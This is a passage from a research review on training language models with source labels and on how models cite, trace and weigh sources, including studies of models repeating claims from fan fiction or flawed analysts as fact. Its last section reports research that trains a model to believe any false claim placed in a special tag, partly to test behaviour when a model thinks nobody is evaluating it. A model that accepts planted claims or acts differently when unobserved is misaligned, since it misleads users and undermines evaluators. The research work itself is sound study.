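Fan and colleagues had their 1.5-billion-parameter models continue 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, with γ set to 1.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance.

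| Label and topic | Model | No label | Label | Amplified label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical news site, health | Trained with addresses | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 |
| Medical news site, health | Standard | 7.98 | 7.79 | 8.12 |
| Britannica, history | Trained with addresses | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 |
| Britannica, history | Standard | 4.88 | 5.60 | 6.45 |
| "Health, knowledge article" | Trained with topics | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
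| "Health, knowledge article" | Standard | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |

Ordinary conditional inference barely changed the ratings of the models trained with labels, while guidance raised them by half a point or more. With Britannica's address, however, the standard model improved more than the model trained with addresses, by 1.6 points compared with 1.0. Training with labels had a clearer advantage with the topic label, even though topic labels had not sped up training.

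The ratings combine four qualities, so they can't show whether correctness improved, and the sample outputs are not encouraging. With a medical news site's address amplified, the model wrote that Paris was known for discoveries including insulin and the X-ray, which were made in Toronto and Würzburg. The label had given the text a medical subject and the confident tone of a press release.

Stronger guidance gives more of whatever the model associates with the label, and in one example this made its answers more absurd. Given a label for a fashion blog and the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", the model continued with "of his taste in makeup" at γ = 2 and blamed too much jewellery at γ = 4. Fan and colleagues present this as a demonstration of control, which it does show well, and warn about hallucination.

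### KoCo's official FAQ

KoCo provides the evidence that comes closest to linking labels with truth. It labels each page's source, content and stability, so a mathematical proof might be "evergreen" and a share price "ephemeral". Li and colleagues compared the labels chosen by their tagger, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, with those chosen by larger commercial models on 1,000 pages. The labels matched about 82% of the time for source, 83% for content and 76% for stability. This comparison checks only consistency, because the larger models could make the same mistakes.

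They then tested one trained model on TruthfulQA with different labels in front of the questions.

| Source in the label | Content | Stability | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (x.com) | Opinion | Ephemeral | 34.75 |
| Community (4chan) | Opinion | Ephemeral | 35.07 |
| Community (Reddit) | Discussion | Ephemeral | 35.35 |
| No label | | | 36.61 |
| Academic (official documentation) | Instructional | Long-term | 37.89 |
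| Publication (official FAQ) | Instructional | Long-term | 40.39 |

The order is what one would hope for, and Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned how source characteristics relate to factual reliability. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of the unlabelled score is about

√(0.366 × 0.634/817) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.4 points if their errors are independent, and 1.7 points if the correlation between answers is 0.5. The FAQ label's gain of 3.78 points is then 1.6 or 2.2 standard errors. The losses under the three social media labels are all about one standard error or less.

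These are probably cautious estimates. The same model answered the same questions each time with only the label changed, so the correlation may be well above 0.5. The scores also don't correspond to whole numbers of questions, which suggests that the test gives partial credit, and this usually reduces random variation. But the FAQ label is the best of five. The gain is probably more than chance, but its size is uncertain.

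It is much less clear that the FAQ label made the model more truthful. Official FAQs give careful answers, many of which correct misunderstandings, and such answers also score well on TruthfulQA. A model imitating an FAQ would therefore favour corrective answers even if it had learned nothing about which publishers are accurate. The labels in the table also change the source, content, stability and address at once. A better test would keep the FAQ format and change only the publisher, say from a health agency to a company selling miracle cures.

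Worse models sometimes scored higher on TruthfulQA in the MeCo experiments, and the pattern is stronger in Li and colleagues' work. They also trained smaller models from scratch. After only 0.8 billion tokens, these models were close to guessing on most other tests, but they scored between 48.5 and 50.7 on TruthfulQA, far above the 40.39 under the FAQ label. Their TruthfulQA scores generally fell with further training. A label could therefore raise the score by making the model less confident about everything, including the myths.

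The two papers' results are also hard to reconcile. When Li and colleagues tested the original MeCo model with the addresses that Gao and colleagues had invented, its TruthfulQA score fell from 36.33 to 36.09. In the original experiments, the fact-checking address had raised the score by 1.6 points. Differences in the test set-up may explain the discrepancy, but gains of a point or two on TruthfulQA evidently don't carry over reliably between experiments.

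KoCo's own results give little sign that the source field matters. Li and colleagues repeated the training with one field missing each time. The ten-task average was 53.48 with all three fields, 53.43 without source, 53.46 without content and 53.32 without stability. The 0.05-point drop without source is far too small to distinguish from chance, though Li and colleagues read the results as evidence that each field contributes something.

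The result also doesn't show that source information is useless. The starting model had already trained on 144 billion tokens of text with web addresses in front, so leaving the source out of the last 8 billion couldn't undo what it had learned. The tagger also had the address as input when it filled in the other two fields, and a label like "opinion" or "reference" can reveal a good deal about where a page came from.

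### What a plain question gets

A user who asks when a bridge opened, without naming a source, benefits from labels only if they have improved the model's default answer. Conditional inference and guidance do not change that default.

Cui and colleagues trained their 7.5-billion-parameter model on a general mixture of about 106 billion tokens, labelling only some of the mathematics and code.

| Label in front of the test question | Average over eight tests |
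|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| Low | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 |
| Medium | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 |
| High | 51.7 |

Standard training also averaged 46.8, and the researchers had tried the labels on that model too. Nearly all of the 6.3-point gain therefore depended on supplying a label. The second-highest label worked best, which the researchers could learn only by trying every label.

Putting a written critique before the question raised the average even higher, to 55.7. But the standard model also rose to 49.6 with a critique chosen from 50 candidates, so some of the apparent benefit of labelled training again comes from a better prompt.

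KoCo provides better evidence that labelling can improve a model's default behaviour. Li and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters from scratch on 24 billion tokens. On plain prompts, the model trained with labels averaged 40.84, compared with 38.15 for standard training. Two tests of everyday reasoning, one of which has only 100 questions, account for four-fifths of the gain. The labelled model scored 2.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, but this is weak evidence that it was less truthful, given how that test behaves with small models. The labels seem to have helped the model learn faster, but the results don't show that it came to prefer better sources.

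A developer could also add the label automatically, so that users never see it. Cui and colleagues did something close to this in later finetuning, putting quality labels in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Average scores rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. But an automatic label has to suit every question, so it would be something like "high quality" instead of the name of the county archive. Suppose the grader had given "high" to the archive page and to two well-written forum posts. The probability of 1932 under that label would be one in three, up from one in nine, but the model would still favour the wrong year. The archive's own label would give the right year, but whoever chose it would already need to know which source to trust about bridges.

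Combining the two policies might avoid this. A developer could keep all nine pages under their labels for most of training, then use only the more reliable pages in the unlabelled cooldown. Only 1932 would then appear without a label, which should move the model's default towards that date. The news outlet experiment by Berglund and colleagues supports this, since GPT-3 adopted the claims of whichever outlet the unlabelled text had supported. The developer would still need a filter for the cooldown, but its mistakes would do less harm. The model would already have trained on any wrongly excluded page under its label, so a later prompt with that label could still draw on it.

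## Remembering and citing where a claim came from

If a model is trained with source labels, a user can prompt it with an archive's address and see what text it predicts would follow. To check an answer, though, the user has to go from the claim back to its source. The same need arises when a journal retracts a paper, because a model that learned from the paper may keep repeating its findings.

If a model generates the claim that a bridge opened in 1923, and eight forum posts in its training corpus contain the same claim, researchers can look for the source of the model's answer in three ways. In intrinsic citation, the model uses only its weights to output the name of a training document that supports the answer. Influence estimation calculates how much the answer would have changed if a given document had been left out of training. Text matching searches the corpus for passages that share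 the answer's wording.

| Method | What it could return for "1923" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic citation | The name of a post that gives 1923 | Whether the model learned the date from that post or from the other seven |
| Influence estimation | Documents ranked by their estimated effect on the answer | Whether those documents support the claim |
| Text matching | Pages that contain the same words | Whether any of those pages affected the answer |

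None of these methods can show that the date is right. Even a perfect citation or text match would lead only to forum posts, because the archive page gives a different year.

### Teaching a model to cite

Work on intrinsic citation began with *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024). The method first trains a model on documents that contain identifiers. Instruction tuning (finetuning on example requests and responses) then teaches the model to give an identifier with each answer.

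The experiments used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 100,000 short documents about invented people. One document might say where Lora Johnston works and when Isaiah Brown was born. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of the surnames of the people in it, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". Instruction tuning covered half of the documents, and the main test asked about the other half, so the model had to cite documents it had never practised citing. The software let it produce only identifiers that existed in the corpus.

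Khalifa and colleagues compared several positions for the identifier. Putting it once at the start or once at the end gave poor citations, perhaps because the model linked it to the document as a whole instead of to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked. Putting it once at the end also worked when they trained the model to recite the rest of the document between its answer and the citation. An identifier at the start also made the answers themselves less accurate, possibly because the model came to rely on seeing one before recalling anything. Gao and colleagues solved a similar problem with web addresses by using a cooldown.

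With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. With random eight-digit identifiers, it answered 95.9% correctly and cited 39.8% of those correctly, so it got both right about 38% of the time. The surnames helped a little, but the model wasn't simply copying them from the question, since its ten most likely identifiers for two people with the same surname hardly overlapped.

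Teaching models to cite sources reduced their general language ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose even without identifiers, since the biographies didn't resemble ordinary prose, but it rose most when the identifier followed every sentence. That placement also increased the number of tokens by about 80%. The recitation method harmed language ability less, though it makes every answer longer.

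The model also needed to see several versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Likewise, a model might easily recall a date that appears on many pages without being better able to cite any of them. Apart from these copies, Khalifa and colleagues placed each fact in exactly one document, so their results don't show how a model would choose among eight posts.

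### Citing real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the repeated identifiers on more realistic text, where they no longer worked. Their corpus had 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, Common Crawl, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as identifiers. They trained Qwen-2.5 models on it, the main one with 7 billion parameters.

The proposed method, Active Indexing, adds 2.75 billion tokens of training text written by other language models. Some of this text consists of questions about a named document's contents. The rest combines facts from several documents and cites a title for each fact. The table gives the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations that were correct.

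| Training before instruction tuning | Scientific papers | Fictional documents | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20.0 |
| Title after each passage | 2.4 | 2.4 | 24.1 |
| Title after each fact | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Active Indexing | 32.6 | 24.4 | 30.9 |

Wikipedia titles are usually the names of people, places or things, so a model can often guess them from the question, which makes scientific papers a harder test. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 93% accuracy on the science questions but cited none of the right papers, although the researchers couldn't restrict it to valid titles.

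Guessing likely titles explains only part of Active Indexing's citation accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained another model on the fictional documents alone and grouped its test questions by how closely the correct title resembled the question and answer. The model cited the correct title 56% of the time when the resemblance was strongest and still 40% of the time when it was weakest.

A model can also store a document's title without being able to cite it for an answer. One model trained for many passes on documents with their titles at the end named the right title 74.6% of the time when shown the whole document, but 6.0% of the time when given only a question and its own answer. Active Indexing raised these figures to 95.2% and 54.2%.

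When the prompt contained the correct answer instead of the model's own, the figure rose further, to 66.4%. The model has evidently learned to match a statement to a document that supports it, including statements it didn't produce. This ability is useful for checking facts, but the citations are weak evidence of where the model learned them. If asked about the bridge, such a model might cite a forum post when it answers 1923 and the archive when it answers 1932, regardless of which pages shaped its answer.

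### Estimating which documents mattered

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it. Nobody can afford to do this for every page in a large corpus, so researchers estimate the result from gradients. For a training document z and a question q, the standard estimate is

influence = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This formula resembles the product of gradients from the tag experiments, but adds a term, H⁻¹, that corrects for the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the parameters would move. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models.

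*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this method, called TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its training corpus. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. For 51.5% of about 5,400 facts, at least one of TrackStar's ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. For BM25, an old keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, the figure was 84.5%.

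TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding text that changed the model's predictions. One more training step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's passages. In a smaller test, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the passages TrackStar retrieved.

Many influential passages supported the answer only indirectly. The model correctly said that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked most influential was about a political scientist who shared his first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models got larger and trained for longer. But taking an extra training step on a passage at the end of training measures how it would affect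 the finished model, which may differ from how it affected the model when it first appeared in training.

Retraining provides a stricter check. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They trained another without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and without many of the sentences that mention only one. The first model learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested, and the second failed on only 261 of those. Some facts may have survived because the filter missed an alternative name, but others probably had no particular source to remove.

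Sindlinger and colleagues then tested influence estimates on the 261 facts that did depend on the missing sentences. With the best method, only 26% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact. With another leading method, 66% mentioned just one half. The models were far smaller than current ones, and influence may be easier to interpret in larger models.

Newer methods are faster, but their accuracy is still low. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) estimate influence from a model's activations instead of its gradients. They scored methods by how well their predictions of the effects of different training data subsets correlated with reference measurements. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens, STRIDE had the best score, 0.167, where 1 would be perfect. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language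 Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark, DATE-LM, as finding that no single method is best for every purpose.

STRIDE also assumes that the effects of individual documents add up, which would fail badly for the bridge. If the model copies frequencies, the probability of 1923 is 8/9. Without one forum post it would be 7/8, a drop of

8/9 − 7/8 = 1/72

or 1.4 percentage points. Eight such drops add up to 11 points, yet removing all eight posts together would take the probability from 89% to zero. Each post looks almost irrelevant because the others make the same claim. Removing the archive page would change the answer by 11 points, so a perfect one-at-a-time measurement would rank it as the page with the largest effect, even though it contradicts the answer.

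### Finding the same words

Text matching avoids these calculations, so it works on much larger corpora. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the full training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, which for the largest model was 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds long, unusual runs of words from a model's answer that occur verbatim in the corpus, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer.

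Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the documents on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.82 and the first five averaged 1.50. For most pages from pretraining, users can also see the original web address. In one example, the model's response included the date the Space Needle was built, and the user could open a matching page to check which site had published it. This works even if the model hasn't memorized the address, because the index stores it.

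Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. Dagli and colleagues show why with an experiment in which they leaked mathematics problems into a model's finetuning data, then searched for the copies by text similarity. The search found the copy for 89.8% of the problems the model had memorised and 94.2% of those it hadn't, so finding a copy did not indicate that the model had memorised the problem.

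Exact matching also works poorly on paraphrased text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a method that compares overlapping fragments. The forum posts about the bridge are all worded differently, so a search for the model's exact sentence might miss most of them and return a page about another bridge that opened in 1923. Several matches may also be copies of one text at different addresses.

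### Whether a retraction requires memory

There is a good argument that a model must remember where it learned a claim if it is to revise its trust in the claim later. Suppose a model has learned the opening dates of two bridges, one only from the county archive and the other only from a newspaper. It started with even odds on each date and now gives each 9 to 1 in favor. The archive's records then turn out to be forged. The odds on the first date should return to even, while the odds on the second should stay at 9 to 1. A model that had stored only the odds couldn't treat the two dates differently.

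With several independent sources, each one multiplies the odds by some factor:

odds now = odds before × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Withdrawing a source means dividing its factor out of the model's belief, which requires knowing which sources contributed to that belief and how much each one counted. Current citation methods train models to name a single supporting document, which would not be enough for a claim that appears in several places.

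Existing models often fail at an earlier step, identifying which articles have been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three openly available models on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. All the articles had attracted wide attention, and the journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted.

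The models did have some relevant knowledge. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted articles, whereas chance agreement would have produced about 0.5, and they very rarely called a sound article retracted. Many of their wrong answers said only that the title and abstract mentioned no retraction, which suggests the models had looked for the answer in the prompt. Thelwall suggests they may have stored news of retractions in a form that a title and abstract don't usually retrieve.

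The argument from retractions is about revising trust. A model may not need to remember sources to trust some more than others in the first place. In the tag experiments, the model learned more from definitions with a reliable tag, even though a probe couldn't recover which tag had introduced an alias. The tag may have affected learning at the time and left no usable record. If so, a change in the tag's reputation would affect what the model learned next, but not what it had already learned.

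Later work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that any accidental record of individual documents is faint. Their probes could tell early aliases from late ones, but when every alias appeared in both training stages, with different questions in each, the probes identified a particular question's stage only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even this signal disappeared after further training on a mix of both stages' data. The probes tested for time rather than source, but pretraining also mixes documents from different sources, so traces of each document's origin might fade in a similar way.

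Active Indexing shows that developers can deliberately create a record of where a claim came from, but a model would still have to connect that record with news of the retraction. Suppose one model cited scientific papers as well as Huang and colleagues' model did (32.6%) and recognised retractions as well as the best model in Thelwall's test (18%). If the two abilities were independent, it would do both about 6% of the time. If it could use a web search to check for retractions, it would do both at most 32.6% of the time.

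Developers could instead try to remove the retracted claims. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and trained models to forget the answers to one set. With one method, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used for training, but only from 85% to 78% on the other set. The model had mostly unlearned its answers to particular questions while retaining the claims behind them.

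Another method did make a Llama model fail on both sets. But the model's accuracy on claims from other papers fell from 84% to 66%, and its score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, from 65% to 51%. Removing a claim thoroughly seems to damage a good deal of other knowledge, at least with these methods.

Paul and colleagues found the papers by comparing a public list of retractions with the training corpus, so the models didn't need to remember any sources. A developer who keeps each page's address could do the same for a discredited website, then train the model on corrections or leave the pages out of the next training run. This requires a record of where claims came from, but the record can be kept outside the model. However, the corpus record shows only which pages contained a claim, not how much each page contributed to the model learning it.

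An extension of the tag experiments could test whether a model keeps a usable record of sources without being trained to cite them. Researchers would first teach the model new aliases under two equally reliable tags, then show it new examples where one tag was always wrong. They would then ask again about the earlier aliases, without showing any tag. If accuracy fell more for aliases introduced by the discredited tag, the model must have kept some link between those claims and their source, even if no probe could find it. If accuracy fell equally for both groups, that would suggest that the tag's influence had ended when the model learned the definitions.

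## How models judge sources they read in a prompt

If a model can search the web, the pages it finds are in its prompt, usually with their addresses, so it doesn't have to recall where it learned a claim. When those pages disagree, models already rely on some more than others (effect 3), even without source labels in pretraining, though it is less clear that they rely on the right ones.

### Agencies, newspapers and people online

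Schuster and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled test, using the invented sources described earlier. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The two descriptions in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, and both were plain tables so that writing style couldn't influence a model's choice between them. They measured how far naming the sources shifted the model's answer.

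A model might give answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Measuring the change removes any bias towards A unrelated to the source. The researchers also showed the models every pair in both orders, because many models favour a particular position.

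The overall ranking, with government agencies first and newspapers second, was fairly consistent across models. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both private individuals and social media users. But the ranking shows little about how strong the preferences were. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, leaned 29.6 points towards a government agency when the other table had no source, but only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user. The presence of a named source seems to have affected that model's choices much more than the kind of source.

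All the models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age, gender and whether a newspaper was local had only weak effects.

Asking a model directly which of two sources is more credible doesn't reliably predict which source's facts it will repeat. The researchers compared the models' answers with their behavior in the experiment for 15 contrasts between sources in 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference pointed the same way as the one in the experiment but was stronger. In 38 cases, about a fifth, it pointed the opposite way.

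Even the preferences that models do show in their behaviour can be fragile. Showing a social media user's table twice overturned the ranking of sources in every model.

### Ratings of real outlets

An invented agency has no record of accuracy, so these experiments can't show whether models trust the right sources. Studies of real news outlets can, at least roughly. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these ratings with a list that combines six sets of human ratings.

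All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On those, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the human experts. If the models' differences from the experts were unrelated, two models would correlate at about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The models evidently differ from the experts in the same ways, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text.

This limits what can be gained by asking several models. If each of n raters correlates with the experts at v, and with each of the others at r, the average of their ratings correlates with the experts at

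v × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

With v = 0.5 and n = 9, this gives 0.87 for r = 0.25 but only 0.55 for r = 0.79, which is barely better than the 0.5 for one model. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is approximate for ranks.

Some errors came from misidentifying the site. Five of the nine models identified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. For unfamiliar sites, larger models more often gave no rating, while smaller ones more often gave made-up answers.

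Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, one of the six sets in the combined list. It describes these ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats agreement with them as agreement with one professional standard. The six sets agree closely with each other, so the larger concern is that the raters may share a point of view.

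A model could still have learned which outlets are reliable but fail to use that information. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news sites. Half had high reliability ratings and half had low ones, and each half included both popular and obscure sites. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. They then told it what figure one of the sites gave and asked again. They had made up this figure by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three.

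Across 13 models, including GPT-5, how much a site's figure changed the model's answer was almost unrelated to the site's reliability. The site's popularity had about twice as much influence, but this was also small. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sites. Several simple instructions helped, including asking the model to rate the site's reliability before it answered.

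These results may make the models look a little worse than they are. The researchers assigned figures to sites at random, so within the experiment a reliable site was no more likely to be right, and a site's record in political news may be a poor guide to its accuracy on Haitian schools. But the models had no information about the random assignment, so if they had taken reliability into account in the way people expect, the effect should still have appeared.

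### The outlet's politics and the article's content

In Yang and Menczer's study, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning American outlets more favourably than right-leaning ones, relative to the experts' ratings. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed this, and telling it to answer as an Independent brought its ratings closest to the experts'.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, looked at which articles models cite. They collected 1,340 pairs of news stories from 2024, each pair covering the same event from a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet, and had five models answer a question using both. Their index is

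(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

The averages ranged from 5% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 11% for the larger, with GPT-4o at 9%. This means that between 52 and 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning outlet. The imbalance is fairly small, although it could add up over millions of answers.

Removing the outlets' names from the articles substantially reduced the imbalance. Swapping the names between the two outlets' articles shifted citations further in the same direction, by about the same amount again. The name therefore mattered more than the text. Consistent with this, GPT-4o could identify an outlet's leaning from its name 99.8% of the time, but an article's leaning from its text only 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

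*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with 12 models and 3,855 news events. Larger models tended to choose articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers moved those outlets' names to right-leaning articles, the models often chose the right-leaning articles instead. Telling models to be unbiased had little effect in this study, and in the experiments by Dai and colleagues it usually made the imbalance worse.

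Neither result shows that the models respond to politics itself. Yang and Menczer note that the left-leaning outlets in their data tend to have higher expert ratings, so a model that simply preferred reliable outlets would cite left-leaning ones more often. Their comparison subtracts the expert rating to account for this, and some bias remains. The citation experiments make no such adjustment, so they could partly be measuring reasonable trust. Dai and colleagues advise against hiding outlets' names, because models would then lose a useful sign of credibility.

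### Knowing a source is bad and using it anyway

The clearest failures involve sources that hardly anyone would trust. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites, and labelled each with a matching web address. They instructed the models they tested to ignore untrustworthy sources. In one task, the only relevant document was from an untrustworthy source, so the model should have said that it didn't know. In another, a good source and a bad one gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary when given a good source and a bad one, each containing a claim the other lacked.

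The table gives the percentage of cases each model failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason at length before answering.

| Task and sources | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, 4chan only | 99.5 | 37.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| Question, fan fiction only | 99.8 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Conflict, Britannica and 4chan | 10.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Conflict, Britannica and fan fiction | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
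| Conflict, Britannica and Reddit | 27.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Summary, Britannica and 4chan | 19.7 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
| Summary, Britannica and fan fiction | 29.5 | 6.7 | 33.5 | 48.7 |
| Summary, Britannica and Reddit | 60.2 | 57.3 | 68.2 | 60.8 |
| Summary, *New York Times* and Reddit | 79.3 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 86.7 |

o3 almost always chose an encyclopedia's figure over one from a short story, yet when the story was all it had, it repeated the story's figure as fact 99.8% of the time. It seems to have judged well which source was better but hardly ever recognized when a source was too poor to use. Given the pages about the bridge, such a model would choose the archive's 1932 over the forum's 1923, but would answer 1923 if a search returned only the forum posts.

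Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning shows how a false claim can end up in a model's answer. In one case, the model wrote that fan fiction isn't a factual source and that it should use the document with caution. It then drafted a vague sentence about grants, but ended up naming the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

Some failures in the table are less serious than others. A Reddit post may well be right about an obscure agency, so including its claim in a summary is a smaller mistake than quoting fan fiction. The conflict task also counted "I don't know" as a failure. In a version with real articles from Reuters and from unreliable sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, but it declined to answer about 22% of the time, which would account for nearly all of those failures. Each document showed its source's address and also imitated its source's style, so the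 results don't show which of the two the models used.

These models are now well over a year old, but newer ones have a similar problem. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates, then gave its own. In one case three sources put a company's customer retention at around 82%, while an analyst said 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. The study had 2,400 participants, and the standard error for that many is

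√(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) ≈ 0.010

or one percentage point, so the interval should have been about 4 points wide instead of 0.06.

When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, every model found this flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, most of them still gave the analyst considerable weight. Pradhan and Goley measured that weight on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the analyst's number. Averaged over three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better, at 0.48 and 0.58. Part of the problem was that the models couldn't always detect the flaw, since in the marketing scenario they seldom found it even in isolation. But technical jargon from the wrong field had little influence in any scenario, so sounding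 scientific wasn't enough to sway the models.

A checklist naming the exact errors to look for lowered Opus's score by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones. It lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.22 and 0.04, respectively. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, a description that seems too harsh for these two models but is fair for some of the others. A user would also have to know what was wrong before writing such a checklist.

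Shopping and travel agents are also swayed by a source's name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They first identified which websites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements. They then examined pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, counting only pairs from which the model chose exactly one item. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Changing only the site's name on an item also changed how often models chose it.

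### Where the preferences come from

These preferences could also come from training after pretraining. Song and colleagues trained models on pairs of better and worse choices, a common step at that stage. When the better item usually came from one site, the models learned to favour that site, and balancing the pairs weakened an existing preference. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models built on the same pretrained Llama model but trained differently afterwards. They also searched ten pretraining corpora for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts, which don't distinguish praise from criticism, didn't explain how the models ranked the outlets. Fox News had many such mentions and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had few and ranked high.

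Even if pretraining with web addresses taught a model which sites are accurate, later training could strengthen, weaken or replace what it had learned. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that a model pretrained this way might do better on their test. But they point out that the existing ones are small and haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so a fair comparison is still hard.

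### Training a tag that models believe

Developers can also deliberately train a model to trust a label. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) aims for a single model that accepts any claim placed in a special "facts" tag. This could help researchers test how a model behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is evaluating it. Slocum and colleagues instead finetune a model on thousands of documents that assume a claim is true, which requires a separate training run for each claim or set of claims.

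Sutradhar and Roger took thousands of mostly false claims and had a language model write hundreds of documents about each. They put the claim in the tag, followed it with one of the documents, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the document but not the tag:

loss = − log P(document | claim in the tag)

This is the same formula as in metadata conditioning, with a claim in place of the web address. The training data also included some true claims, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant.

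Then they put new false claims in the tag and asked questions that depended on them. For example, the claim might be that New York was Canada's capital and stood in the Himalayas, and the question might be how high above sea level Canada's capital is. They counted a response as belief only if the model used the claim without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

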